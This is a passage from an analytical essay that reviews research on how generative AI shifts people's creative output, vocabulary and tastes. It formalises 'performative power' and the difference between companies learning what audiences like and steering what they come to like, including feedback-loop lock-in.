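The stories also became more alike. On a scale from 0 to 100, a story's similarity to the average of its group was 0.9 points higher with one idea and 0.7 points higher with up to five. Scores among people who wrote alone spanned only 8.1 points, so each increase was about a tenth of that range.

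Performative power is easier to estimate from how similar each story is to the AI idea its writer would be offered, because this similarity describes one person's work instead of a group's. It averaged about 83 for people working alone and 4.3 points more for those who could request one idea. If the population is these writers and the action set includes offering one idea, $P \geq 4.3$ points. The estimate includes the 18 of 100 writers who never requested the idea, so the effect on those who did was probably larger.

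This is an effect on stories written with the generator available, and the same people might write their next story as they would have anyway. However, *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) cites a follow-up study in which works stayed more alike after people lost access to AI, which suggests that some of the influence lasts.

Writing assistants can also affect their users' opinions. Jakesch and colleagues (2023) found that using an assistant whose suggestions favoured one side of an issue shifted people's own views on it, as Wei, Xie and colleagues note in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026). Here the population is the assistant's users, the action is changing which side it favours, and the outcome is their opinion on the issue. The result doesn't show whether the users' taste in writing changed.

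### From lost diversity to performative power

Most studies of makers measure diversity, meaning how much the works in a group differ from one another. A generator can shift what people make, which is the kind of change $P$ measures, without changing diversity. If it made every writer's story slightly sadder by the same amount, the stories would differ from one another as much as before.

A fall in diversity does imply that people have moved. Suppose two stories score 0.2 and 0.8 on a scale from happy to sad, and a generator brings both to 0.5. The gap between them falls by 0.6, and each story has moved by 0.3. In general, the gap between two works cannot change by more than the sum of the distances that the two works move. Let $D$ be the average gap over all pairs now, and $D_f$ the average gap if the operator takes action $f$. Averaging over all pairs then gives

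$$P \geq \frac{|D_f - D|}{2}.$$

This bound follows from the definition of $P$, but the diversity studies do not calculate it. It holds only if the distance satisfies the triangle inequality, meaning that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. Cosine distance, which many studies of text use, does not satisfy it, so halving their published figures may not give a valid bound.

Diversity and $P$ change at different rates as more people use a generator. Suppose every story written without AI has a unique plot, while half of those written with a certain generator share one plot. If 20% of writers use it, 10% of all writers end up with the shared plot instead of their own, and two stories picked at random have the same plot only 1% of the time ($0.1^2$). If everyone uses it, those figures rise to 50% and 25%. When few writers use a generator, it can therefore change many works while hardly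 reducing diversity.

*Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* studies this growth in adoption. As more people worked with the same AI agent, individual works got better and took less effort, but the works as a group became less diverse. Diversity fell less when people interacted with the agent in finer steps and when different people's agents behaved differently.

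A model's own output can be much more uniform than human work. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) cites three studies by Moon, Green and Kushlev in which human essays added two to eight times as much diversity to a collection as GPT-4 essays did. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes an extreme case in toy design, where only 6% of ChatGPT's ideas were unique, while all of the human ideas were. If people submit such ideas nearly unchanged, their output will shift a great deal even if they have learned nothing from the model. But comparing AI essays with human essays does not show that anyone has started to write differently.

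### When AI made ideas more diverse

*How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues, 2024) found the opposite effect on diversity. More than 800 volunteers from over 40 countries looked at example ideas, then suggested a creative use for an everyday object, such as a tyre or a shoe. Depending on the condition, none, a few or many of the examples came from ChatGPT. The rest came from earlier participants in the same condition, so each condition built up its own history, much like the separate worlds in Music Lab.

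People who saw many AI ideas produced ideas that differed more from one another, and that diversity also grew faster over time. Seeing only a few AI ideas did not have this effect. The amount of AI exposure did not affect how creative individual ideas were, as scored by a language model trained to match human ratings. Telling people which examples came from AI had no overall effect either.

Ashkinaze and colleagues' result may differ from Doshi and Hauser's because participants used the AI ideas differently. Doshi and Hauser's writers asked for a starting point and built on it, while Ashkinaze and colleagues' participants only saw AI ideas among other examples, and nobody told them to use any. Another possible explanation is that the AI ideas replaced human examples, which may have been similar to one another because earlier participants had borrowed from the same pool. The tasks also differed,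 so the two experiments can't show which explanation is right.

*One Tool, One Taste?* (2026) finds the more familiar trade-off in websites that people build by describing them to an AI coding tool. Individual sites become more creative, but the collection becomes less diverse. The paper also cites a synthesis of earlier work in which the loss of diversity depends on when AI enters the creative process.

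The inequality above works equally well for a rise in diversity, since $P$ ignores direction.

### More pictures and more new subjects

Image generators let artists produce far more work, which makes novelty harder to compare. Zhou and Lee (2024) found that artists on an art-sharing site became more productive after adopting these tools, but the average novelty of their ideas fell. Zhou, Lee and Gu (2025), in *Who expands the human creative frontier with generative AI*, looked instead for the most unusual works. They followed 31,076 digital artists on a large platform from August 2021 to December 2023 and compared those who adopted AI with similar artists who did not.

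The researchers described each picture's subject in text and placed it as a point in a space where similar subjects lie close together. They then drew the smallest shape that enclosed all the points and counted the works at its corners as new contributions. Before image generators became popular, the two groups' shapes were similar. After the release of the open model Stable Diffusion 1.5 in October 2022, the adopters' shape grew faster and had more corners.

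The adopters found more new subjects in total, but a smaller share of their works was new. Suppose an artist makes 10 pictures a month, one of which has a new subject. If the artist then makes 40 a month and two have new subjects, the number of new subjects doubles while their share falls from 10% to 5%. Zhou and colleagues found no sign that AI helped artists discover new subjects other than by increasing how much they made.

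At first, a small number of artists accounted for most of the gain, but it later spread to more of them. Among artists who adopted AI, the top 10%'s share of new contributions fell from nearly 35% before the generators to about 23% at the end of 2023, while it stayed above 30% among artists who did not adopt AI.

These results are weaker evidence of cause than an experiment would provide, because artists chose whether to adopt AI. Matching can make adopters and non-adopters look alike beforehand, but an artist who was about to become more adventurous might also have been more likely to try a new tool. No single company controlled the whole effect either, since anyone could modify Stable Diffusion and share the result. Zhou and colleagues compared subjects and deliberately left out visual style, so a generator's house style could have spread through the adopters' work without affecting these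 results.

### Human works that lose buyers or never appear

Generators can also affect people who never use them. *Dream machine* (2026) describes a Stanford business school study of an image marketplace that began selling AI-generated images alongside human-made ones. The total supply of images rose sharply, while the number of human-made images fell. Buyers chose AI images over human-made ones.

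The effect on artists depends on why fewer human-made images appeared. Some artists may have left the marketplace, and others may have stayed but switched to AI. An investigator could measure the marketplace's power more directly than any other operator's, because the marketplace decides whether to admit AI images.

The buyers' choices are evidence about consumption, not taste, because there were suddenly many more images to choose from.

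Generative AI has had a similar effect on human authors. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) uses software to detect AI writing in the full text of each book, and finds that the influx of AI-written books reduced sales of books by human authors. Readers may still benefit from lower prices and more choice. Falling sales could lead authors to write differently or stop writing, but sales figures alone cannot show whether they did.

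### Words people pick up from chatbots

The best evidence that a generator has changed people's own habits comes from language. Written text is hard to use as evidence because AI may have produced it. For example, *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) identifies words that models overuse and tracks some of them in news writing in ten languages, but a journalist can publish such a word without having chosen it. Unscripted speech largely avoids this problem.

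Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, analysed 824,634 podcast episodes that a classifier had judged to be unscripted. They used synthetic control to estimate how often people would have said "delve" without ChatGPT. The estimate combined the frequencies of other words that had followed the same trend before ChatGPT's release and that ChatGPT did not favour. Between 13 and 18 months after the release, the share of science and technology episodes containing "delve" was about 44% higher than the estimate.

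The rise was 31% in business podcasts and 32% in education podcasts, although the education figure could more easily have arisen by chance. Sports podcasts showed a slight fall. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common and 8 less common, but many of these changes were too small to be sure of. When the researchers repeated the analysis using false release dates for ChatGPT, set before its actual release, the average effect was close to zero.

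When a word is rare, even a large relative rise in its use is a small absolute change. If 2% of episodes would have contained "delve" without ChatGPT, a 44% increase brings the share to about 2.9%. If the population is episodes and the action set includes releasing ChatGPT, this hypothetical case gives $P \geq 0.009$. Unlike an experiment on a few users, this estimate includes the effect on speakers who picked up the word from other people.

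The increase in writing seems to have been much greater. Mezeklieva (2026), in *Machine Speech, Human Speech*, cites a rise of more than 1,500% for "delve" in major scholarly databases between 2022 and 2024. The two figures cover different kinds of language, but one would expect a larger increase in writing if AI wrote or edited many of the papers.

Other studies of speech have found similar results. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia*, compared more than 30,000 machine-learning papers with 1,000 conference talks and found that words such as "significant" had become more common in both. Speakers may have used AI to prepare their talks, so the podcasts are better evidence. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) also looks for such words in conversational podcasts, using about 11 million words from before 2022 and 11 million from after.

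### An experiment with two synonyms

Yakura and colleagues also tested the effect directly, with 496 native English speakers. Participants played a guessing game in which a chatbot described pictures. The researchers had secretly told the chatbot to use one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup", chosen at random for each participant. After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, participants described new pictures aloud without the chatbot.

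Participants used a given word 58% of the time if the chatbot had used it and 23% of the time if the chatbot had used its synonym. The reported difference was 36 percentage points. If the data point is a person's probability of using each word, then $P \geq 0.36$ for these participants and any action set that includes swapping the synonyms. Only 15 participants noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary.

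Finally, participants had to choose between the two words for a picture, and they picked the chatbot's word 63% of the time. If the chatbot had used the other word, they would have picked the original one only 37% of the time on average, so swapping the chatbot's word moved the choice by 26 percentage points. This resembles a test with reference works, because the two options stay the same whatever the chatbot does. But participants chose only minutes after the game, and choosing between "mug" and "cup" is very different from liking a different kind of novel.

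### When people avoid the machine's style

In the podcasts, "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" stayed more common, but "delve" peaked around the middle of 2024 and then fell below its expected level, by 15% in science and technology podcasts and 30% in business podcasts. By then, many people knew the word as a sign of AI writing. Newer OpenAI models also used it much less, so speakers may have been avoiding it, hearing it less often, or both.

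When average use of "delve" fell past its expected level, the measured effect would have been zero, even if ChatGPT was still leading some speakers to say the word more and others to avoid it.

Mezeklieva tested what happens when people deliberately avoid AI style. Each participant edited a news article to make it seem more clearly human, then passed it to the next participant. They competed against a simulated AI that had learned from the earlier edits. Participants kept finding changes that they thought helped, but the vocabulary became steadily less varied. This suggests that avoiding a generator's style can narrow people's writing, much as copying it can. However, editing an article many times for another reason might simplify it too, and the experiment does not show how many writers try to avoid AI style in ordinary life.

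The studies of makers measure such different outcomes that no common scale of influence is possible.

| Source | Population | Action | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doshi and Hauser | Writers of very short stories | Offer one AI idea | Similarity of the story to the idea, from 0 to 100 | +4.3 points |
| Ashkinaze and colleagues | People suggesting uses for objects | Include many AI ideas among the examples | The idea each person submits | More diverse ideas |
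| Zhou and colleagues | Artists who adopted AI | Release image generators | Works with new subjects | More in total, but a smaller share |
| *Dream machine* | Artists selling on a marketplace | Admit AI images | Number of human-made images | Fell |
| *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* | Authors of human-written books | Admit AI titles to the market | Sales | Fell |
| Yakura and colleagues | Players of a guessing game | Swap the chatbot's synonym | Chance of using a given word minutes later | 36 percentage points |
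| Yakura and colleagues | Science and technology podcasts | Release ChatGPT | Share of episodes containing "delve" | +44%, later −15% |

### A preference is not a shift

In most experiments on audiences, people compare AI works with human ones. For *LLMs Generate Kitsch*, Klinge, Ortlieb and Koller (2026) had GPT-4o write a new story from the premise of each of ten winning stories from a flash fiction competition. They asked 101 readers to compare the pairs without telling them who had written which story. In 67% of the 505 comparisons, readers enjoyed the AI story more.

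Readers also judged the AI story to be the kitschier of the two 59.5% of the time, and 85.1% of the time among those who defined kitsch as emotionally charged writing. Klinge and colleagues suggest that people may enjoy these stories because they are familiar and easy to follow. If so, the stories appeal to a taste that readers already had.

A preference is how a person ranks two works at one time, while a shift is the difference in their response to the same work with and without exposure to the generator. Suppose a reader rates an AI story 8 and a human story 6, and would still rate the human story 6 after a year of reading AI fiction. This reader prefers the AI story, but their taste hasn't shifted. Another reader rates the AI story only 4, but a year of reading similar stories lowers their rating of the human story from 8 to 6. The generator has shifted this reader's taste by two points,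 even though they still prefer the human story.

The same distinction applies to poems and pictures. Klinge and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Porter and Machery in which people liked ChatGPT's poems more than those of well-known poets. In the online picture test that Chen analysed, the people most hostile to AI art chose an AI picture as their favourite 47% of the time, compared with 60% for the people most favourable to it. Choosing at random would give 52%, since 26 of the 50 pictures were AI-generated. None of these results shows whether anyone's taste had changed.

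What people say about AI music can differ sharply from how they respond to a song. University of Dayton's *Listeners say they hate AI music* (2026) describes research in which 88% of people said they preferred music made by humans. After listening for up to a minute, they rated the same AI-generated song just as highly whether it was labeled AI or human. They probably found out that they liked the song, which does not require a change in taste.

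Liking a song is only one way of responding to it. MIT Media Lab describes an experiment in which 152 people heard instrumental music meant to calm or energise them. They often preferred the tracks made with Suno, but the human compositions tended to have more of the intended emotional effect.

Surveys repeated over time come closer to measuring change, but usually in people's attitudes to AI work rather than in their tastes. The survey reported by Michigan Public found that net interest in AI music fell from −13% to −20% between May and November 2025, perhaps because of the news or the songs people had heard. This could have happened without any change in how they responded to human songs.

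Whether people can detect AI music doesn't show whether it has influenced them, since a person can fail to detect it without having been influenced, or still detect it after years of influence. In *Echoes of Humanity* (2025), listeners did no better than guessing when they compared random pairs of AI and human songs, but they could tell the songs apart when the two were very similar.

Experiments show that labelling a work as AI-generated changes how people rate it. Dolan (2026), in *Bias against AI art is so deep it changes how viewers perceive*, reports that calling a picture AI-generated makes people enjoy it less and can affect how they perceive its colour and brightness. A study mentioned in Music Business Worldwide's *Listeners engage less deeply with music labeled as AI* found that people would pay less for AI music when they knew its origin, mainly because of pop listeners. Because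 the label changes what people believe about one work, these experiments don't show whether months with a generator would change how people respond to other works.

### The closest evidence on taste

One experiment measures how exposure to an AI work affects people's judgement of human work. *Moving the Goal Posts* reports that, when rating a human-made sculpture, people who had first evaluated an AI-made one gave more weight to qualities that AI seems to lack than people who had evaluated only human-made sculptures. The population is the participants, the action is showing an AI sculpture first, and the outcome is how much each criterion matters to them.

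A change in criteria can change which works people like. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a viewer gives technical skill a weight of 60% and personal expression 40%. A sculpture that scores 8 for skill and 5 for expression gets 6.8 overall, and one with the scores reversed gets 6.2. If seeing AI art swaps the weights, the ratings swap too, and the viewer prefers the more expressive sculpture. The experiment tested only the immediate effect of a brief exposure, and that effect may depend on participants knowing that AI made the first sculpture they saw.

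The same work finds a similar change in criteria in Reddit art forums and in reviews on the art site Artnet after ChatGPT's release. That comparison is weaker, because other things changed in those years and the people writing may have changed too.

People's bias against art labeled as AI-made may also make human work seem more creative by comparison. Columbia Business School describes experiments with 28 pictures, half by human artists and half AI-generated in similar styles, in which people valued pictures less when they were labeled as AI-made. As with the sculptures, the standard people use changes, at least while the comparison is fresh in their minds.

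Other effects of brief exposure may be small or absent. Malecki, Messingschlager and Appel (2025), in *The impact of exposure to generative AI art on aesthetic appreciation*, randomly assigned 470 Americans to see AI-generated art with an AI label, the same art with a human label, or no art. The AI label made people appreciate the art less, but seeing art labelled as AI had no significant effect on whether they accepted AI as an artist, felt threatened by it or thought well of careers in art. The sample was large enough to detect differences of about 0.29 standard deviations, but the study could have missed smaller ones. It did not test whether seeing the art changed how people responded to other pictures.

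An older experiment without AI shows that such a test can work. Böthig and Hayn-Leichsenring (2017), in *Taste in Art*, had people rate abstract art before and after a lecture. Ratings rose for some of the pictures after a lecture that showed stained tissue under a microscope, for all of them after a lecture on art history, and for none after a lecture on town history without pictures. Looking at images not presented as art therefore changed how people responded to art, at least for a short time.

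Long familiarity may have a stronger effect. *About the Need for a More Adequate Way to Get an Understanding* gives the example of the Mona Lisa, whose varnish has yellowed. People are so used to this version, in the Louvre, that they typically dislike the more colourful one in the Prado, although its colours are closer to Leonardo's original style. Years of glossy AI pictures might make ordinary photographs look dull in the same way. *Face adaptation to artificial filter characteristics* tests for a related effect, in which looking at blurred or sharpened faces changes how people remember faces.

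The question is still open for AI images themselves. *Creativity and aesthetic evaluation of AI-generated artworks* asks whether extensive exposure to newer images would correct people's assumption that AI art is typically abstract, but this concerns their beliefs about AI art more than their taste. No experiment with songs or stories seems to come as close to testing taste as the one with sculptures.

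Wei and colleagues assume in their mathematical model that users' preferences drift towards whatever a generator produces. They cite three findings in support: AI assistance changes the tone and meaning of people's writing, biased assistants shift opinions, and AI makes people's creations more alike. All three concern people who were using AI to make something, so the drift in an audience's taste remains an assumption.

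## What does the measure say about training on audience response?

A company can reward its generator when people play, finish or share what it makes. The average reward can then rise because the generator gets better at making what its audience already likes, or because the audience comes to like what the generator makes. Hardt and colleagues call the first cause learning and the second steering, and prove that low performative power limits how much a company can gain by steering.

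### Learning and steering

Their argument starts with a predictive model whose operator wants it to make small errors. Let $R(\phi, \theta)$ be the average error of model $\theta$ on people as they are under model $\phi$. When the operator replaces $\phi$ with $\theta$, the new model makes the predictions and also affects the people, so its average error becomes $R(\theta, \theta)$. This quantity, called the performative risk, splits into two parts:

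$$R(\theta, \theta) = R(\phi, \theta) + \big[R(\theta, \theta) - R(\phi, \theta)\big]$$

The operator can estimate the first part from data it already has, and it learns by making that part small. The part in brackets is how much the error changes because people change, and the operator is steering its audience when it makes this part negative.

A creative generator is usually trained to raise a reward rather than reduce an error, but the split works the same way. Suppose a music generator earns an average rating of 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1. A new version would earn 0.65 from today's listeners, but some months after its release it earns 0.70 because listeners have grown fonder of its style. Half of the 0.10 gain comes from the better fit and half from the change in listeners.

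A company that picks its next generator using only past ratings is learning, even if the new generator later changes people's taste. To steer, it has to take that later change into account. Hardt and colleagues mention that it can do this by modelling the audience's reaction explicitly or by choosing between versions with a randomised experiment. A company can steer by experiment without intending to. If it gives two versions to random halves of its listeners for three months and keeps the one with the higher ratings at the end, it may be keeping the one that changed its listeners more profitably.

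### How much can steering gain?

Let $V(\phi, \theta)$ be the average reward of generator $\theta$ from listeners with the tastes they have under generator $\phi$. A company that learns chooses $\theta_L$, which has the highest $V(\phi, \theta)$. A company that steers perfectly chooses $\theta_S$, which has the highest $V(\theta, \theta)$. The advantage of steering is

$$V(\theta_S, \theta_S) - V(\theta_L, \theta_L),$$

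and adding and subtracting the same two terms turns it into a sum of three differences:

$$\big[V(\theta_S, \theta_S) - V(\phi, \theta_S)\big] + \big[V(\phi, \theta_S) - V(\phi, \theta_L)\big] + \big[V(\phi, \theta_L) - V(\theta_L, \theta_L)\big]$$

Let $L$ be the most that the reward can change for each unit of change in a listener's taste. The limit on the advantage then follows in four steps:

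1. The middle difference is zero or negative, because $\theta_L$ is the best generator for the tastes that listeners have under $\phi$.
2. Each of the other two compares the same generator's reward from two audiences, so it is at most $L$ times the distance between those audiences.
3. If $\phi$ is the current generator, replacing it moves listeners by at most $P$ on average. The two differences are then at most $LP$ each, and the advantage of steering is at most $2LP$.
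4. If $\phi$ is an older generator, its audience can be up to $P$ away from the current one, which can be up to $P$ away from the new one. Each difference is then at most $2LP$, and the total is at most $4LP$.

Hardt and colleagues state the $4LP$ limit in Proposition 1, for prediction error and data from any past deployment. They also remark that the distinction between learning and steering applies to other objectives. Their paper does not include the version for rewards or the tighter $2LP$, but both follow from the steps of their proof. For the argument to apply, the action set must contain all the generators involved, including the old one, and listeners must have finished reacting to the generator that produced the data.

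Take $L = 0.5$ and $P = 0.02$, with a reward between 0 and 1. If a generator trained on current data earns 0.70 after its release, no generator in the action set could earn more than 0.72. If it had been trained on data from an older generator and still earned 0.70, the limit would be 0.74.

The limit includes a factor of 2 because the audience's response can lower the reward from learning and raise the reward from steering. Suppose that, with today's tastes, a ballad generator would earn 0.600 and a dance generator 0.599. A company that learns releases the ballads, but listeners tire of them and the reward falls to 0.590. Had it released the dance tracks, listeners would have warmed to them and the reward would have risen to 0.609. Taste moves by 0.02 in each case, and steering would have earned 0.019 more than learning, just under the limit.

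Generators that earn nearly the same reward can make very different music. Hardt and colleagues show that the two solutions must have similar parameters when $P$ is small, but only if the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards in every direction around a single lowest point. The loss of a large neural network is generally not strongly convex.

### A small measured effect is not enough

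The limit is useful only if $P$ is known to be small, but experiments give lower bounds on $P$. If a test finds that one new default moves taste by 0.02, the true $P$ could still be 0.40. With $L = 0.5$, the limit on the gain from steering would then be 0.40 instead of 0.02, so the test does not show that steering would be unprofitable.

If a generator reaches only a small share of listeners, that share could set a low upper bound on $P$ for the population as a whole. But the company earns its reward from its own users, whom it may be able to move much further. Steering them could therefore still be profitable for a company with a small market share.

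A large $P$ also doesn't mean that steering the audience would be profitable. A company might be able to turn most of its ballad listeners into dance listeners and earn the same from them afterwards.

### Generators that optimise for spread

Several published systems already train or select generated content by how people are likely to respond. *Let AI Entertain You* (2023) describes an early one, which produced email subject lines for the neighbourhood network Nextdoor. A language model wrote several versions, and a reward model trained on users' past behaviour picked the one it scored highest. Nextdoor deployed the system and reported higher engagement. Without the reward model, the language model's subject lines were not consistently more engaging, even after extensive work on the prompts.

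Qian, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Designed to Spread*, built a system that edits posts so that more people will share them. They first trained a model on about 12 million posts from X by people interested in films or the 2024 Olympics, to predict the chance that one user will share or reply to a post after seeing it from another. A second model learns to give editing instructions, such as adding emotion or a story to a text, or brightness to a picture. It passes these to GPT-4 and, for pictures, an image generator. The second model is rewarded for increasing the post's predicted spread and for keeping the new version close to the original.

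On 40 test messages, the system raised the predicted spread of text by 20.69% and of images by 11.20%. Simply asking a language model for a rewrite raised it by 14.03% for text and 1.36% for images. In a separate test, 100 users of X saw pairs of original and rewritten posts and said they would rather share the rewritten one 62.36% of the time.

This system learns, but it describes each user by the average of what they have posted and shared before, and that description stays fixed while the editor trains. The editor can therefore earn reward only by changing the post. Qian and colleagues note that their method leaves out changes in the audience over time.

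*From Latent Influence to Language* (Lei, Dang and colleagues, 2026), a successor by some of the same researchers, searches for the combination of features that a similar predictor scores highest for a given audience. It translates that combination into a written description of theme, structure, rhetoric and emotion, and a language model rewrites the post to match. For film fans, the model turned an advertisement for retirement planning into a joke about characters in stressful films who never have a plan. Predicted spread rose by 16.51% among film fans and 40.70% among people interested in SpaceX, compared with 4.49% and 12.01% for the earlier system. Fifty participants preferred the new system's posts over those of the earlier system 64.27% of the time.

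The predicted gains are probably too high, because the same predictor selects the final post and scores it, so versions it overrates are more likely to be chosen. Among film fans, a single plain rewrite by a language model raised predicted spread by 0.55%, while the highest-scoring of six plain rewrites raised it by 7.96%, a difference produced by selection alone. Some of that increase may be real, but only data from posts that people actually saw could show how much.

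The successor also learns from a fixed record of past behaviour. A brand that used it for a year might still change its audience, but the training would not reward the system for that change.

*Recommendation as Generation* (2026) describes a video generator trained partly on live feedback. Its reward combines real clicks, likes and purchases with estimates from the platform's ranking models, because real responses are too rare and too slow to train on alone. Training on live feedback does not necessarily teach a generator to steer its audience. If the reward for each video counts only the response to that video, the generator is not rewarded for making viewers keener on the next one. But if the company keeps updating the generator, more and more of the responses will come from people who have already watched its videos, so it will be learning from an audience it has helped to shape.

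Simulated audiences could make deliberate steering easier. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) presents a model that predicts engagement from a user's history, and its predictions improve as the history grows from 10 items to 150. A company could add generated videos to a simulated user's history and reward the generator for how much that user engages afterwards.

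This would work only if the simulator had learned what causes what. People with many dance videos in their history may like dance because of those videos, or may have watched them because they already liked dance. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe conditions under which past records can reveal how predictions affect people, such as when the operator suitably randomised its predictions. Without such conditions, a simulator can predict engagement well and still be wrong about how a new generator would change it.

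### Training again and again

Companies usually retrain their models. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner review what happens when an operator repeatedly fits a new model to the data collected after deploying the last one. If people react weakly enough and the loss is suitably curved, the models settle at a stable point, where the current model is the best fit to the data it generates. They compare this to an echo chamber, because the operator sees no reason in the data to change the model. A different model might still do much better once people had adjusted to it.

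That theory uses a distribution map without memory. Wei and colleagues add memory with a model in which the generator and the audience's taste change together. Each round has three steps:

1. **Selection.** People see a number of generated works and pick one. The chance of picking a work is proportional to $e^{\tau r}$, where $r$ measures how well the work matches their taste and $\tau$ is how strongly they favour better matches.
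2. **Retraining.** The company trains the next generator on a mixture. A fraction $\eta$ consists of works that people picked, and the rest is reference data, such as human-made works, whose composition never changes.
3. **Drift.** Taste moves a fraction $\beta$ of the way towards the average of what the new generator makes. (This $\beta$ has nothing to do with the position effect in the search studies.)

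In symbols, the drift is

$$w_{t+1} = (1-\beta)\,w_t + \beta\,\bar{v}_{t+1},$$

where $w_t$ is a list of numbers describing taste in round $t$, and $\bar{v}_{t+1}$ describes the average features of the new generator's output in the same way. Both have a length of at most 1.

### A few rounds with two styles

Suppose a generator makes equal numbers of ballads and dance tracks, and listeners' taste is 0.6 for ballads and 0.4 for dance. Let $\tau = 5$ and $\beta = 0.01$, and suppose people choose from a very large number of songs each time. In the first round, ballads match taste better by 0.2, so people choose $e^{5 \times 0.2}$, or about 2.72, ballads for every dance track. If the company trains only on the chosen songs, the next generator makes 73% ballads. Taste for ballads then becomes $0.99 \times 0.6 + 0.01 \times 0.73$, or about 0.601.

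The table continues the calculation and compares it with a generator whose training data are 90% reference songs, split equally between the two styles.

| Round | Ballads made, no reference data | Taste for ballads | Ballads made, 90% reference data | Taste for ballads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.600 | 50% | 0.600 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.601 | 52% | 0.599 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.604 | 52% | 0.598 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.608 | 52% | 0.598 |
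| 4 | 98% | 0.611 | 52% | 0.597 |
| 100 | 100% | 0.85 | 51% | 0.55 |

Without reference data, dance tracks almost disappear within four rounds, while listeners' taste has hardly changed. Their taste then slowly shifts toward ballads, because they hear nothing else.

The split into learning and steering applies to this result. The average match between songs and taste rises from 0.50 at the start to 0.85 after 100 rounds. If listeners had kept their original taste, a generator that made only ballads would have scored 0.60. Learning therefore accounts for 0.10 of the gain and the change in listeners for 0.25. The company only fitted each generator to what people had just picked and never chose one for its effect on taste. Even so, most of the gain came from the kind of change that a steering company would aim for.

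If taste had started at 0.4 for ballads and 0.6 for dance, dance would have taken over instead. Wei and colleagues prove that, without reference data, any single style can be a permanent end state, with taste fully adapted to it. They also prove that a style with a large enough lead will take over, which they call lock-in. For two styles with nothing in common, this second proof covers only cases where one style already makes up more than seven-eighths of the output and taste is already close to that style. The calculation above starts from an equal split, so lock-in can happen well outside those cases.

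Enough reference data prevents it. In the two-style example, the generator always returns to an equal split in the long run if $\eta$ is below $2/(2+\tau)$, which is about 29% for $\tau = 5$. Above that threshold, the long-run split depends on which style listeners preferred at first. If half of the training data comes from listeners' choices, for example, the generator settles at about 73% ballads or 73% dance tracks.

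Reference data also affect listeners' taste. In the last column of the table, taste for ballads falls from 0.60 to 0.55 and is heading for 0.50, because people are hearing a nearly equal mixture. A company that chose 80% dance tracks for its reference data would pull taste towards dance. Wei and colleagues treat the choice of reference data as a way to control where the system ends up, and warn that someone could use it to filter out particular content.

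### Tests with images and text

Wei and colleagues tested the model with real generators but simulated people. For images, they used CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small pictures of ten kinds of object, such as airplanes and cats. In each round, a generator made 10,000 pictures, and a formula with $\tau = 5$ picked 5,000 of them according to the current taste. Taste drifted with $\beta = 0.01$.

When the simulated taste initially favored airplanes and the researchers used no real pictures as reference data, airplanes went from about 10% of the output to more than 95% in 20 rounds. When it initially favored cats, cats came to dominate. In both cases, all ten kinds stayed close to equal when 90% of the training pictures were real. When half were real, airplanes levelled off at around 50%.

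A second type of image generator shifted more slowly, reaching about 59% airplanes after ten rounds. Its pictures also became blurry, because each version learned the flaws of the one before. The text experiment used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and news articles on four topics. When the simulated readers preferred sports and the training used no reference data, sports rose above 90% of the output within ten rounds. GPT-2's results matched the theory less closely than the image generators' did. Even when it trained only on an equal mixture of real articles, it did not produce the four topics equally.

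The researchers also tried to keep four of the ten kinds of picture above 8% of the output each. Their method chose reference data made up almost entirely of those four kinds and let 67% of the training data come from selected generated pictures. All four stayed above 8% after 20 rounds. An equal mixture of real pictures also kept them above 8% when it made up 80% of the training data, but at about one and a half times the assumed collection cost.

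These tests support the model's description of generators, but not its drift in taste, because the researchers programmed that drift. Taste changed in much the same way however much reference data was used, so the differences in output came from the training mixture. A faster drift ($\beta = 0.3$) slowed lock-in at first, because taste moved towards the output while it was still varied, before one kind of picture dominated.

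The tests also do not check the theorem on reference data under the conditions it assumes. With $\tau = 5$, the theorem guarantees a single end state only if selected works make up less than about one part in ten billion of the training data, while the smallest share in the main image tests was 10%. Stability therefore seems to hold at much larger shares than the theorem covers, but the evidence for this comes from experiments and special cases such as the two-style example.

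### One round and many rounds

A one-round experiment can detect very little of this drift. Suppose a random half of listeners get a different generator for one round. Both halves start with the same average taste and keep a fraction $1-\beta$ of it, so any difference between them comes from the last term of the drift equation and equals $\beta$ times the distance between the average features of the two generators' output. Two lists of length at most 1 can be at most 2 apart, so the measured change in taste cannot exceed $2\beta$. If $\beta = 0.01$, the limit is 0.02, even if one generator makes only ballads and the other only dance tracks.

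If the two halves keep their different generators for $n$ rounds, the limit becomes

$$2\big(1 - (1-\beta)^n\big).$$

With $\beta = 0.01$, this is 0.36 after 20 rounds and 1.27 after 100. So with the same generators, a company's $P$ for taste is at most 0.02 over one round but can exceed 1 over 100 rounds.

The limit on what a company can gain by steering grows with the number of rounds it plans ahead. If $L = 0.5$, a company that plans one round ahead can gain at most 0.02. Over 100 rounds, the limit is 1.27, which exceeds the full range of a reward between 0 and 1 and so doesn't restrict the gain at all. A company with a long horizon may therefore find steering worthwhile even when every short experiment suggests otherwise.

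Consumption shows the opposite pattern. In the two-style example without reference data, ballads' share of what listeners hear rises by 23 percentage points in the first round, while taste for ballads rises by about 0.001. A short test would show a large effect on listening and almost none on taste, even though taste later moves by 0.25.

How long this takes depends on $\beta$ and on how often the company retrains. A hundred rounds last about two years if it retrains every week and more than eight years if every month. Wei and colleagues chose their values of $\beta$ for the simulations, so their results do not show how quickly real listeners' tastes would change.

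## How could a generator's power be tested, and how should the result be read?

A company could test its own power by randomising which version of its generator each person receives. If people influence one another's taste, it would do better to randomise whole communities. Outsiders usually can't do either, but they can study what happens when a company replaces its model for everybody at once, as Suno did in September 2026.

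### Randomising people

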